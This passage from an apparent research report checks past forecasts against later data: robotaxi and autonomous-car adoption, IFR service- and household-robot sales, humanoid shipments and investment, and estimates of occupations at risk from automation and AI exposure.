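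China is the other large market. McKinsey puts commercial robotaxi rides there at more than 250,000 a week, compared with more than 450,000 in the United States. The internet company Baidu runs one of the main Chinese services, Apollo Go. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), an account of the company's results, reports that Apollo Go's cars drove about 34 million kilometres (21 million miles) autonomously in the third quarter of 2026 and that the service had reached 30 cities by October. That count includes cities where Baidu is still only testing, such as London and Hong Kong, so it can't be compared directly with Waymo's 15. The distances can be roughly compared, and Waymo drove 33 million miles in California alone during the same quarter.

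### Forecasts of fleets, miles and revenue

Most fleet-share forecasts in the Agrawal review put automated cars at 10 to 25% of all vehicles by 2030 and above 50% by 2050. The agreement on 2030 rests on a handful of sources. In 2020, Statista, a market-data company, forecast 10%. In a 2019 study for Florida's transport department, Concas and colleagues gave a range starting at 18.5%. In 2014, Townsend forecast 25 to 35%.

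Americans own nearly 300 million cars and trucks, and Waymo's 4,000 are a little over 0.001% of them. For driverless vehicles to make up 10% of the American fleet by the end of 2030, their number would have to grow about ninefold every year for four years. Americans buy only about 16 million new vehicles a year, or 64 million in four years, so nearly half of those would have to be driverless to reach 10%. Even if all of them were, the share would still be below 25%.

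Software updates could in theory get round this limit by turning cars already on the road into Level 4 vehicles. Tesla announced in 2016 that it was fitting all its new cars with the hardware for this. But updates would have to reach about 29 million cars to bring the share to 10%.

In a 2018 study of how automated vehicles would affect the workforce, Yankelevich and colleagues forecast that Level 4 vehicles would make up 20% of the fleet in 2028. That is now impossible, because 20% of the fleet is close to 60 million vehicles and Americans will buy only about half that many before then.

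The most extreme forecast of use came in 2017 from RethinkX, a think tank that studies technological disruption. According to Agrawal and colleagues, it forecast that 95% of miles travelled would be in fully autonomous vehicles by 2031. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo was driving in California at a rate of about 133 million miles a year, which is about 0.004% of the roughly three trillion miles Americans drive annually. Doubling that share to allow for Waymo's other states and its competitors still leaves it below 0.01%.

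Revenue forecasts have later target dates, so for now they can be judged only by the growth they still need. In 2017 the market-research firm Strategy Analytics forecast a global market for autonomous vehicles of $800 billion in 2035, rising to $7 trillion in 2050. Alphabet reports Waymo's results inside a division called Other Bets, which had revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, including some from internet services. At that rate, the division brings in about $1.5 billion a year, and a business of that size would have to double every year for nine years to reach $800 billion. The comparison is a little unfair because the forecast covered the whole world and private cars as well as taxis, but adding the Chinese services would remove only one or so of those doublings.

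Some forecasts were so broad that they would be hard to prove wrong. In 2018, analysts at S&P Global forecast that autonomous vehicles would make up 2 to 50% of new sales between 2030 and 2040.

### Private cars: the date keeps moving

Some evidence about forecasts for 2030 is already available, because forecasters who publish regularly have lowered their own numbers. McKinsey surveys industry leaders every two years, and its 2025 respondents gave later dates than its 2023 respondents for most uses of autonomous driving.

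| Milestone | Expected in 2023 | Expected in 2025 | Years away in 2023 | Years away in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis at large scale worldwide | 2029 | 2030 | 6 | 5 |
| City pilots of private Level 4 cars | 2030 | 2032 | 7 | 7 |
| Driverless trucks viable | 2031 | 2032 | 8 | 7 |

In the two years between surveys, the forecast date for private Level 4 cars moved back two years, so they came no closer. The date for robotaxis moved back one year, so they came a year closer. If the forecasts kept slipping by a year at every survey, robotaxis would reach large-scale use in 2035 and driverless trucks would become viable in 2039. Two surveys are too few to establish a trend, but this calculation shows the uncertainty better than the dates alone.

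The respondents also raised their estimates of development costs, by 50 to 60% for autonomous trucks but only slightly for robotaxis. McKinsey thinks this is because companies already run robotaxis at some scale and so have a better idea of what they cost. If so, the forecast dates for trucks will probably slip further than those for robotaxis.

The experts also lowered their expectations for Level 3, where a person must still take over on request. In 2023, 52% of them expected the mass market for private cars to move to Level 3 or higher. Two years later only 39% did, and 49% expected it to centre on "Level 2+" by 2035. Level 2+ is the industry's name for advanced systems that steer and control speed while the driver keeps watching the road.

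The World Economic Forum and the Boston Consulting Group expect few cars to have Level 3 because handing control back to a person within about ten seconds is risky and the manufacturer becomes liable for crashes while the system is driving. Level 3 also costs $7,000 to $10,000, nearly as much as Level 4, because it needs almost the same equipment. A Level 2 system costs less than $700 and a Level 2+ system up to $3,000. Level 3 buyers would therefore pay almost as much as they would for a driverless car but still have to stay awake.

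Because of technical and regulatory barriers, the World Economic Forum expects only 4% of new personal cars sold in 2035 to have any Level 4 ability, and some of those to have it only on highways. In September 2023, S&P Global Mobility forecast less than 6% for 2035 and no Level 5 cars. Both forecasts are for sales, and because cars stay on the road for many years, the share of the whole fleet would be much lower. The older forecasts of more than 50% by 2050 could come true only if the share rose very steeply after 2035.

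In its 2023 forecast, S&P Global Mobility also expected Level 2+ and Level 3 systems together to reach at least 31% of new sales by 2035. Drivers using Level 2+ must watch the road at all times, so sales could reach 31% even if hardly any of those cars drove themselves.

The World Economic Forum's paper also concedes that earlier predictions "have tended to be overly optimistic", and S&P Global Mobility says "more than a few consultancies" were among those carried away by the excitement, which it thinks peaked in 2018. Neither organization evaluates its own past forecasts. The World Economic Forum estimates that a technological breakthrough could raise its 4% figure to 7.5% and that hostile regulation could cut it to 0.5%. Even 7.5% is well below the shares that forecasters gave for 2030 a decade earlier.

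### Were the cautious forecasts too low for robotaxis?

Several companies gave up after 2020. Ford, which had planned robotaxis for 2021, announced in October 2022 that it was dropping its work on fully self-driving cars and took a $2.7 billion loss. That same year Zoox, a robotaxi developer owned by Amazon, said the technology needed for deployment was 20 to 30 years away, the longest horizon of any company in the Agrawal review. Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, 17 years before 2042, the earliest date in Zoox's forecast. That forecast was far too pessimistic if "deployment" meant the kind of service Waymo now runs, but it can't be judged yet if it meant cars that can go anywhere.

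S&P Global Mobility's forecast from September 2023 allows a firmer test because it includes numbers. The firm expected robotaxis to stay inside carefully mapped areas for the foreseeable future and not to become widespread within a decade, with fewer than 800,000 vehicles sold worldwide in 2035. So far, it has been right about the mapped areas. People may disagree about whether 15 American cities after three years counts as "widespread", but the service has spread faster than the tone of the forecast suggested.

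Waymo reportedly wants to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, which would mean adding 12,000 in 2027. Annual additions would then have to grow by almost 70% a year to reach 800,000 in 2035. The firm's analyst Jeremy Carlson also thought that volumes in the hundreds of thousands a year were "quite likely" before 2030. It isn't clear which kinds of vehicle he meant, but if he meant robotaxis, that part of a supposedly gloomy forecast already looks high.

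The forecast of how many cities would have robotaxis has held up so far. In April 2025 the World Economic Forum and the Boston Consulting Group expected at least 13 cities to have significant robotaxi fleets in 2025 or 2026. Bloomberg estimated that Waymo had about 100 cars or more in each of eight metropolitan areas in September 2026. If 100 cars count as a significant fleet, and if the six Chinese cities named in the paper have fleets of that size, the total is 14. However, the forecast looked only one to two years ahead, and the forecasters already knew about several of the planned launches.

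Their forecast for 2035 looks more cautious. They expect large fleets in 40 to 80 cities, up from 14. That means growth of 12 to 21% a year, whereas the number of such cities more than doubled between 2024 and 2026. They argue that each new city takes so much time and money that supply will limit growth until at least 2030. Waymo lists 15 more American cities as its next markets, and if it builds large fleets in all of them within a few years, the lower end of the range will look too low.

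Some caution about that seems warranted, because even Waymo, the company that has done best with robotaxis, expands more slowly than it plans to. When it raised $16 billion in February 2026, it said the money would help it enter more than 20 additional cities that year, including London and Tokyo. It was then in six metropolitan areas. By the end of October it was in 15 cities and had two months left to add more than ten others. Its reported target of 8,000 cars by the end of December would have required it to double its fleet in ten weeks.

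McKinsey's respondents moved their robotaxi date back by a year while Waymo's rides were tripling. Waymo's growth doesn't necessarily contradict the delay, because the respondents were forecasting large-scale use around the world. They expected robotaxis to take three to seven years to become widely available in every region, with China and the United States well ahead of Europe and the rest of Asia. The same forecast could reasonably seem too pessimistic to someone in San Francisco and too optimistic to someone in Madrid.

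Forecasts that robotaxis would work in cities have proved correct, but forecasts that they would be profitable remain unsettled. Investors valued Waymo at $126 billion in February 2026, which makes Ford's exit look expensive. But Other Bets, the division that includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter, about $5.50 for every dollar of revenue.

In 2026, regulators interrupted growth at short notice in both leading countries. China suspended robotaxi authorisations for several months after about a hundred vehicles went out of control in Wuhan, and restored them by July, as San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*. In the United States, Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months, and its rides in California fell from a peak of about 330,000 a week in April to about 288,000 in July and August. It resumed freeway driving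 at the end of July, and weekly rides reached a record 357,000 in September. In November, a California regulator barred its cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo halted freeway rides across the country, according to CNA's *Waymo pauses robotaxi rides on US freeways after California ban* (2026).

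## How accurate were forecasts of service robots and humanoids?

Forecasts of service robots are harder to check than forecasts of factory robots or robotaxis, because the IFR has repeatedly changed which machines it counts. Judged by its published figures, the forecasts it made between 2012 and 2016 for professional service robots were 16 to 46% too low. Its 2019 and 2020 forecasts for three years ahead were 2.6 to 6.5 times the number it later counted. Forecasts of household robots also went from too low to too high. Most forecasts of humanoid sales are not due yet, but a prediction that investors would lose interest in humanoids has already proved wrong.

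### Professional robots and the warehouse boom

Professional service robots include warehouse vehicles, milking machines and cleaning robots for public buildings. The IFR forecasts their sales by surveying the companies that make them. Its yearly questionnaire went to more than 1,000 companies and asked for the previous year's sales and expectations over the next four years, according to the IFR's *Introduction into service robotics* (2021).

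Until 2016 the IFR mostly published its forecasts as four-year totals. The forecasts below come from its *World Robotics 2009* (2009), its 2013 report, *World Robotics 2016* (2016) and three trade-press articles: Vision Systems Design's *Market for service robots strengthens, especially for professional use*, and Computer & Automation's *Results of the study World Robotics 2012 Service Robots* and *Service Robot market growing* (2014). The sales counts are sums of the IFR's yearly figures. The figures for 2014 and 2015 come from Robohub's *IFR's two reports for 2015 show double digit growth*, and those for 2016 and 2017 are calculated from percentages in the IFR's *Service robots* (2018). The count for 2010 to 2013 assumes that sales in 2009 and 2010 were equal.

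| Forecast published | Years covered | Robots forecast | Robots counted | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2009–2012 | 49,000 | 63,000 | -22% |
| 2010 | 2010–2013 | 80,000 | 68,400 | +17% |
| 2012 | 2012–2015 | 93,800 | 111,100 | -16% |
| 2013 | 2013–2016 | 94,800 | 154,200 | -39% |
| 2014 | 2014–2017 | 134,500 | 242,700 | -45% |
| 2016 | 2016–2019 | 333,000 | 612,800 | -46% |

Most of the underestimate came from warehouses. Makers sold 1,376 logistics systems in 2012, mainly automated guided vehicles, which carry goods around a building without a driver. That year the IFR forecast sales of just over 10,000 between 2012 and 2015, but makers sold more than 31,000 in 2014 and 2015 alone. Sales then rose from 26,300 in 2016 to 69,000 in 2017 as online retailers automated their warehouses.

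Forecasts for established products were closer. In 2013 the IFR expected defence and milking robots to make up 55% of sales over the next four years. It forecast sales of 24,500 milking robots, or about 6,100 a year, and thought this was probably conservative. Farmers bought about 5,300 in 2016, so that forecast was somewhat high, while the forecast for the total was 39% too low. Makers of milking robots know roughly how many farms might buy one, but surveying existing makers is a poor way to find out which new product will soon sell in large numbers.

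IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2019 Service Robots* (2019) reported that makers sold 271,100 robots in 2018, up 61%, and forecast sales of more than a million for 2022. The table compares that forecast with the outcomes in the next four reports, which are IFR (2020), IFR's *Service robots hit double digit growth worldwide* (2021), IFR's *Sales of robots for the service sector grew by 37% worldwide* (2022) and IFR's *Staff Shortage Boosts Service Robots* (2023).

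| Year | Robots forecast | Robots counted | Growth forecast | Growth reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 361,300 | 173,000 | 33% | 32% |
| 2020 | 495,500 | 131,800 | 37% | 41% |
| 2021 | 700,100 | 121,000 | 41% | 37% |
| 2022 | 1,019,300 | 158,000 | 46% | 48% |

The forecast for 2022 was 545% too high, but the forecast growth rates were almost exactly right. Compounded, the four forecast rates would have multiplied sales by 3.76, compared with 3.77 for the four reported rates.

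Both results can be true because each report starts from a different set of companies and robots. If sales grew 41% to 131,800 in 2020, they were about 93,500 in 2019, but the IFR had counted 173,000 for 2019 in its report a year earlier. The 2018 figure had already shrunk between reports in the same way, from 271,100 to about 131,000.

The counts shrank because of several changes in coverage. In 2021 the IFR introduced a new classification that left out military robots and remote-controlled inspection machines. IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2021* (2021) also mentions a "major clean-up" of the supplier list. Inspection and maintenance robots made up 39% of sales in 2018, or about 106,000 machines. Makers sold fewer than 2,800 of them in 2024, according to IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025). The IFR later moved medical robots to their own category, which took another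 16,700 machines out of the 2024 count.

Part of the error in the 2019 forecast therefore came from its starting point. Applying the same growth to the corrected 2018 figure of 131,000 gives about 493,000 robots for 2022, still 212% above the count. The reported growth rates may be unreliable too, since companies that have gone out of business don't answer surveys. If those rates were right every year from 2018 to 2025, sales in 2025 would have been near 870,000. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) counted almost 250,000 for 2025, from a sample of 238 suppliers, and strongly discourages comparing one year's report with another's. A year earlier the federation knew of 944 service robot producers, so its count surely misses some sales. Actual sales in 2025 were probably between the two figures.

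Anyone who planned around the forecast of a million robots in 2022 was still badly misled. Forecasts over shorter periods were not much more accurate. On 28 October 2020, the IFR forecast 240,000 professional robots for that year, but the later count was 131,800. The annual count did not pass 240,000 until 2025. The IFR's forecast of 537,000 for 2023 was 162% above the 205,000 that IFR (2024) reported.

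Transport and logistics robots are still the largest group, with 117,500 sold in 2025, 47% of the total. That is only about 6% more than the 111,000 automated guided vehicles in the 2018 count, even though the IFR reported that logistics robots grew 14% in 2024 and 21% in 2025. The 2018 count included vehicles that follow markers on the floor, which ISO 8373 does not treat as robots because they cannot find their own way.

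### Household robots, which mostly clean floors

In 2009 the IFR forecast sales of 4.8 million domestic robots over the four years to 2012, or 1.2 million a year. That was probably too low, as sales were 1.96 million in 2012 alone. Its next forecast, made in 2013, was good. It expected sales of almost 15.5 million over the four years to 2016, and makers sold about 11.8 million in the last three of them. If sales in 2013 were between those of 2012 and 2014, the forecast was 2 to 13% too high.

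The later errors were much larger. In 2016 the IFR forecast sales of 42 million personal and domestic robots, including toys and educational robots, for 2016 to 2019. Makers sold about 55 million, so the forecast was 23% too low. As with professional robots, the IFR raised its forecasts after the boom. Its *Service robots global sales value reaches 12.9 billion USD* forecast more than 55 million household robots for 2022. The 2019 summary forecast 61.1 million for the same year, apparently because it started from the 2018 total for all personal robots, 16.3 million, instead of the 12.2 million household robots. In 2020 the IFR forecast 55.3 million personal robots for 2023.

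Sales fell far short of those levels. The IFR counted almost 19 million domestic robots in 2021, and its growth rate for 2024 implies about 18 million consumer robots in 2023. Forecasts for 2022 and 2023 were therefore around three times too high. The IFR counted only 5.1 million consumer robots for 2022, but this almost certainly reflects a change in which companies answered its survey, since the figures for 2021 and 2023 are both much higher.

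The latest figures are higher but still short of 55 million. The IFR put sales of consumer robots at 34.2 million in 2025. According to IDC, a market-research firm, makers shipped 11.2 million home cleaning robots in the second quarter of 2026, including 7.9 million robot vacuums (每日经济新闻, *机构：二季度全球家用清洁机器人市场出货约1120.5万台 同比增长21.5%*, 2026). At that rate, they would ship about 45 million home cleaning robots a year.

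Floor cleaners dominate the household robot market, with more than 11.6 million of the 12.2 million units sold in 2018. Price is one reason. Basic robot vacuums cost less than $100 by 2020, according to IFR's *Service robots record sales worldwide up 32%* (2020). They also suit almost any home, because most floors are flat and close to a socket, and a robot that misses a corner does no harm. Robot lawnmowers are also sold in ordinary shops, but in 2019 the IFR thought their market was limited because they couldn't work on all types of ground and had limited battery range.

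Care at home lacks those advantages, and robots for it have sold slowly. In 2013 the IFR conceded that robots to assist disabled people had "not taken off" as expected, with 159 sold in 2012. It still forecast sales of about 6,400 robots for elderly and disabled people between 2013 and 2016, or 1,600 a year. In 2024 it registered 536 robots for care at home, a third of that yearly rate. The IFR explains that these robots have to work in less orderly surroundings and meet higher standards of safety and reliability because their work involves people.

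### Units beat the forecast while revenue missed it

From 2016 to 2019, household robots sold in larger numbers than the IFR had expected but brought in much less money. In 2016 it forecast revenue of $22.4 billion from personal and domestic robots over those four years, which was 71% more than the actual revenue of about $13.1 billion on the first published figures. Its forecast for units was 23% too low.

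Prices account for the difference. The forecast implied an average of about $530 a robot, but the actual average was about $240. The IFR expected buyers to move up to better machines. Household robots sold for about $325 on average in 2015, and the forecast implied an average of about $430 over the next four years. In the IFR's *31 million robots helping in households worldwide by 2019* (2016), its president, Joe Gemma, said the next generation of robots would be more capable and open up new fields. Instead, people mostly bought more of the same machines, and cheaper ones.

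Professional robots show a different pattern.

| Robots and years | Error in units | Error in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Professional, 2013–2016 | -39% | +1% |
| Professional, 2014–2017 | -45% | -5% |
| Professional, 2016–2019 | -46% | -27% |
| Personal and domestic, 2016–2019 | -23% | +71% |

The IFR forecast $17.1 billion in revenue from professional service robots for 2013 to 2016, and the yearly figures add up to almost exactly that. Most of the revenue came from expensive machines. Medical robots were 8% of units but 44% of revenue in 2012, so a surge in warehouse vehicles raised the number of robots sold far more than it raised revenue. The vehicles also got cheaper, with the average price of a logistics system falling from about $142,000 in 2012 to about $35,000 in 2017.

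A change in sample can also make a forecast look accurate. IFR's *Why service robots are booming worldwide* (2017) forecast about $27 billion in sales of professional service robots for 2018 to 2020, and the published figures for those years add up to $27.1 billion. But the 2020 figure comes from the new sample, which put 2019 revenue at $6.0 billion instead of the $11.2 billion that the IFR had reported a year earlier. If revenue on the old basis had grown by 12% in 2020, as it did in the new sample, the three-year total would have been about $33 billion and the forecast 18% too low.

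### Humanoids in 2025 and 2026

Estimates of how many humanoid robots have shipped differ widely. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites 19,100 worldwide from the research firm Smart Analytics Global, more than 22,000 from Counterpoint, and over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone according to a Chinese industry alliance. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) cites nearly 25,000 from IDC. The highest count is more than 50% above the lowest, so a forecast for 2026 could be correct by one count and 50% too high by another.

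All of them show rapid growth. Counterpoint's total for the half-year was up almost 300% on a year earlier, and IDC's was up 432%. Counterpoint then counted more than 16,000 shipments in the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total to over 38,000, according to 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Another quarter like the third would bring the year's total to about 54,000, which is 9% of the number of industrial robots that factories installed in 2025.

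Far fewer humanoids do useful work. Makers sold about 7,000 full-size humanoids (taller than 140 cm) for commercial and professional use in 2025, according to the IFR, whose count excludes those for research and entertainment. Even these often need a person to operate them remotely, and most of their uses are still specialised, so fewer than 7,000 worked unaided.

*Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) described industry as a growing customer in the first half of 2026, but Counterpoint found that most of the third-quarter growth came from robots serving the public in parks, shops and other venues. At a theme park in Zhuhai, for example, a robot from the Chinese maker AgiBot gives tea ceremony demonstrations. The park pays for the robot, but it is closer to an attraction than to the factory worker that most forecasters had in mind.

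Goldman Sachs forecast that factory humanoids would be economically viable by 2027. In September 2026 the IFR still saw no strong business case for them, particularly in industry, citing training and maintenance costs and missing safety standards. The forecast could still prove right if factories start buying humanoids for profit during 2027.

Goldman's dollar forecasts look better, and the older one seems too low. AgiBot took in close to 2 billion yuan ($300 million) in the first half of 2026 and shipped 9,700 humanoids, 43.1% of Counterpoint's total, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That is at most about $31,000 a robot. At that price, 54,000 robots would bring in about $1.7 billion this year. The market would then have to grow less than fourfold to reach Goldman's 2022 base case of $6 billion by the mid-2030s.

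A price of $31,000 may not last, though. Robot vacuums became cheap as they spread, and humanoids have yet to reach meaningful economies of scale, according to Liao (2026) in *China's robot vacuum makers race ahead as innovation cycle outpaces smartphones*. Once they do, revenue could fall short of forecasts, as it did for household robots.

### A forecast that was too cautious

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field that grades its own predictions, forecast that investment in humanoids would trail off as companies struggled to find a product that customers wanted. State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* marks this as a miss. Investment rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to roughly $3 billion in 2025. Even if the forecast meant only that investment would stop growing, it was 53% too low.

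The reviewers had good reasons for doubt. The robots were expensive and hard to fit into a customer's operations, and few had gone beyond demonstrations. The reviewers now think they were wrong to assume that investors would wait for evidence of sales. Investors instead put money in because the AI models behind chatbots might also make robots useful for many kinds of work. The reviewers still think their doubts about customers may prove right, and the IFR's remarks about the weak business case in industry support those doubts.

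The American start-up Figure raised more than $1 billion of the 2025 total at a valuation of $39 billion, 15 times its valuation 19 months earlier. This explains only part of the forecast's error, because the other humanoid companies raised just under $2 billion, more than the entire field had raised in 2024.

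## What happened to the occupations rated easiest to automate?

Most of these occupations kept growing, but more slowly than others. Across 21 countries, employment rose by an average of 6% between 2012 and 2019 in the half of occupations that researchers had rated riskier, and by 18% in the other half. The ratings were a fair guide to which occupations would do worse, but far fewer than half of all jobs disappeared. Newer ratings of exposure to artificial intelligence (AI) have a similar record so far. The clearest sign of trouble is among workers in their early twenties, and researchers disagree about whether AI caused it.

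### How 47% of American jobs came to be "at high risk"

The best-known rating comes from Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013). With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read the job descriptions of the 70 occupations they felt surest about. They labelled each one automatable or not, based on whether they thought computer-controlled equipment could do all its tasks, given enough data.

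They then used a statistical model to extend these labels to 702 occupations. The model used nine measures from O\*NET, a US Labor Department database that describes what each occupation involves. The measures represent three kinds of work that Frey and Osborne considered hard to automate: handling objects in awkward settings, creative work, and dealing with people. They fitted the model to the 70 labelled occupations to estimate how the measures related to the labels. The model then gave every occupation a score *f*, which they converted into a probability of automation, 1/(1 + e^−f). A score of zero gives a probability of 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as the score rises.

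Frey and Osborne called an occupation "high risk" if they put its probability of automation above 70%. Those occupations accounted for 47% of US jobs in 2010, about 65 million of the 138 million jobs the study covered.

To check the model, they trained it on half of the labelled occupations and tested it on the other half. When given one occupation that the experts had labelled automatable and one that they had not, the model rated the first as more automatable about 89% of the time. So the model could largely reproduce the experts' labels, but the test did not show whether those labels were right.

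Some of their labels are questionable. Coelli and Borland (2019) point out in *Behind the headline number* that the experts labelled accountants and auditors fully automatable, although much of that job is interpreting a company's records and interviewing its staff. The model also gave higher probabilities of automation to occupations that need more manual dexterity, even though dexterity was supposed to be an obstacle.

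The share of US workers rated at high risk also depends heavily on the 70% cut-off. On Coelli and Borland's count of jobs, the share is 64% with a 50% cut-off and 31% with a 90% cut-off. Nothing in the method justifies choosing one of these cut-offs over another.

### Was it a forecast?

Frey and Osborne wrote that the high-risk occupations were potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and that they were not forecasting changes in the mix of occupations. They were blunter in the 2017 journal version, as quoted by Coelli and Borland: "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". On that reading, the 47% figure measures exposure to automation and does not forecast how much will occur.

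Readers had some reason to take the 47% for a forecast. Frey and Osborne suggested reading the probabilities as "a rough timeline", with the riskiest occupations "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon". They also argued that truck driving would soon be automated, but the industry experts in McKinsey's latest survey don't expect driverless trucks to become viable until 2032.

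Many others reused the scores. According to Coelli and Borland, the consultancy Deloitte applied them to Britain in 2013, the bank economists Brzeski and Burk to Germany in 2015, and the World Bank to 40 developing countries in 2016. Other researchers produced versions for Australia, Japan, Singapore and South Africa. As with the forecasts of self-driving cars, many similar estimates came from one source. Reusing the scores abroad means assuming that an occupation involves much the same tasks there as in the United States.

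Some researchers got much lower figures by estimating risk from the tasks that individual workers reported, because people with the same job title often do different things. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* estimated that 9% of jobs across 21 countries were automatable, from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria. A later estimate by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, was 14% on average and 10% for the United States. Another estimate of this kind, by Arntz and colleagues, put 9% of US jobs at risk. Coelli and Borland think it fell so far below 47% mainly because its data sorted workers into only 39 broad groups, not because people in the same occupation do different tasks. The true share of automatable jobs remains unknown, which is another reason to test the ranking of occupations instead of the total.

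### Slower growth, not disappearance

The main test is by Georgieff and Milanez, and the OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) summarises it. They compared the OECD's own risk estimates for 38 occupations in 21 countries with employment growth from 2012 to 2019. The estimates, which average 14%, came from a 2012 survey of workers and ranged from 1% of jobs for chief executives to 50% for food preparation assistants.

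Employment grew by 6% in the riskier half of occupations and 18% in the less risky half, leaving the riskier half about 10% smaller than if it had grown as fast as the other. Only a few occupations shrank. The largest fall, 13.5%, was in a catch-all group of clerical workers, and most of the others that shrank were also in the riskier half.

This result supports the ranking of the occupations but not a forecast of mass job loss. Suppose a study rates cashiers as easier to automate than nurses, and over the next decade cashier jobs grow by 3% and nursing jobs by 20%. The rating was right about which occupation would grow more slowly, but a forecast that cashier jobs would vanish would have been badly wrong.

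Even the ranking of occupations by estimated risk matched later changes in employment only loosely. Food preparation assistants had the highest estimated risk of all 38 occupations, yet their numbers grew faster than those of any other group except information technology professionals.

Countries with more jobs at risk did not lose employment either. Employment growth was above average in Slovakia, which had the highest share of jobs at risk (35%), and below average in Norway, which had the lowest (6.5%). The OECD suggests that automation raised productivity, which lowered prices and increased demand, so employers needed more workers elsewhere. It found faster productivity growth in the countries at higher risk, but calls this evidence only suggestive. Recovery from the financial crisis also helped employment in this period, although the countries hit hardest by the crisis were not those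 with the largest share of jobs at risk.

Some of the slower growth in the riskier occupations could reflect fewer people available for these jobs, instead of machines reducing the number of jobs on offer. In 2012, 74% of workers with little education were in the riskier half of occupations, compared with 13% of highly educated workers. The share of people with little education in the working-age population then fell by four percentage points.

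Coelli and Borland ran a similar test on Frey and Osborne's own scores, using US employment from 2013 to 2018. High-risk occupations grew by about 7.4% and the others by 10.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Using the full range of probabilities instead of two groups, they found that an occupation scored at 100% grew 6.6 percentage points less than one scored at zero. That difference was statistically significant, but the scores explained only about 2% of the variation in growth.

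The scores also added little to the distinction economists already drew between routine and non-routine work. Office and sales jobs, which involve a lot of routine mental work, grew by only about 1% in those five years, while other broad groups grew by 11 to 12%. Once Coelli and Borland allowed for these groups, the link between the scores and employment growth was no longer distinguishable from zero. The model also rated personal care aides high risk, but their number rose from 1.14 million to over two million.

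Five years is shorter than the forecast's "decade or two", so this test can't show what will happen by the 2030s. But the high-risk occupations would have to start shrinking quickly to fit the popular reading of the 47%.

### The occupations that writers used as examples

In a 2022 article for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), Michael Handel examined what had happened to 27 occupations that widely cited works on automation had named as the next to disappear. He could also compare the actual changes with the BLS's ten-year projections for each occupation.

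| Occupation | Projected growth, 2008–18 | Actual growth, 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | +22% | +49% |
| Customer service representatives | +18% | +32% |
| Heavy truck drivers | +13% | +9% |
| Cashiers | +4% | +3% |
| Computer programmers | -3% | -41% |
| Telemarketers | -11% | -51% |
| All the named occupations | +7.8% | +7.5% |
| All US jobs | +10.1% | +6.6% |

The named occupations grew slightly faster than total US employment, and their share of it held steady at about 21%. The projection for the group was almost exact, but only because large errors for individual occupations cancelled out, as they did for regions in the IFR's 2024 robot forecast.

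The number of telemarketers and programmers fell steeply, although changes in how the government classifies occupations may account for some of the decline. Both occupations had already shrunk by 30% or more between 1999 and 2009, before the recent advances in AI and robotics, so older technology or the movement of work abroad could have caused much of the fall.

Handel reads the 47% as a forecast that the number of jobs will fall by that much in 20 years, which Frey and Osborne did not say. His calculation still helps show how extreme this popular reading is. Employment would have to drop by about a quarter every decade. Between 1999 and 2018, only 15% of occupations shrank that fast, and they held 9% of jobs at the start.

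### Goldman Sachs's 300 million

The best-known newer estimate comes from Goldman Sachs economists Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues (2023), who wrote in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* that generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, could expose 300 million jobs to automation.

Goldman Sachs economists judged in 2023 that generative AI could do 13 of the 39 kinds of work activity in the O\*NET database. They assumed that it could handle tasks up to level 4 on the database's seven-point scale of difficulty, and they ruled out occupations that mostly involve outdoor work or physical labour. Across more than 900 US occupations, they estimated that AI could do 25% of the work on average. They then extended the estimate to other countries, assuming no effect on farming in emerging economies, and arrived at 18% of work worldwide.

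The 300 million figure is the share of work AI could do, expressed as full-time jobs. If AI could do a quarter of the work in each of four jobs, that counts as one full-time job, even though all four people might keep working. The estimate therefore doesn't mean that 300 million people will lose their jobs.

Hatzius and colleagues also made a rougher estimate of how many jobs AI might replace. For illustration, they assumed that AI would replace workers if it could do at least half of their tasks. That came to 7% of US jobs, or about 11 million on the BLS's 2019 count. AI would assist workers in another 63% and leave 30% unaffected. They gave no date, made the estimate conditional on AI delivering what its makers promised, and expected new jobs to offset the losses, as in the past.

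The result depends heavily on the assumptions. With much weaker AI, the exposed share of US work fell from 25% to 14%, but with much stronger AI it rose only to 27%, probably because the AI was still limited to the 13 activities and excluded from physical work. Combining AI with robots raised the share to 35%. The economists listed earlier estimates for comparison, including 38% from Hawksworth and Berriman of the consultancy PwC and 47% from Frey and Osborne, and noted that some of these also covered robots.

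The two best-known ratings also disagree about which jobs are most exposed. Frey and Osborne expected most transport jobs and much of factory production to be automated in a first wave. Hatzius and colleagues put exposure at only 11% for transport and 9% for production, but at 44% for legal work, which Frey and Osborne had rated fairly safe. Only office and administrative work ranks high in both. Ratings go out of date when the technology changes, so the OECD's fairly good result for older ratings is weak evidence that the new ones are accurate.

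### Which score?

Researchers have since built many other exposure scores. A widely used set by Eloundou and colleagues rates a task as exposed if AI could at least halve the time it takes. Other scores count what people ask chatbots to do, but each company's customers are different. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) compared eleven measures across 22 broad occupational groups. Rankings from different waves of data on Anthropic's Claude agreed closely, with correlations above 0.85, where 1 would mean an identical order. Correlations between the Claude rankings and those from Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's ChatGPT and a population survey were between 0.43 and 0.79.

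The choice of users also affects conclusions about jobs. Occupations with higher exposure had lower projected employment growth for 2024 to 2034, but reweighting the data to match the actual workforce about halved the strength of the link. The growth figures are BLS projections, so the comparison tests one forecast against another.

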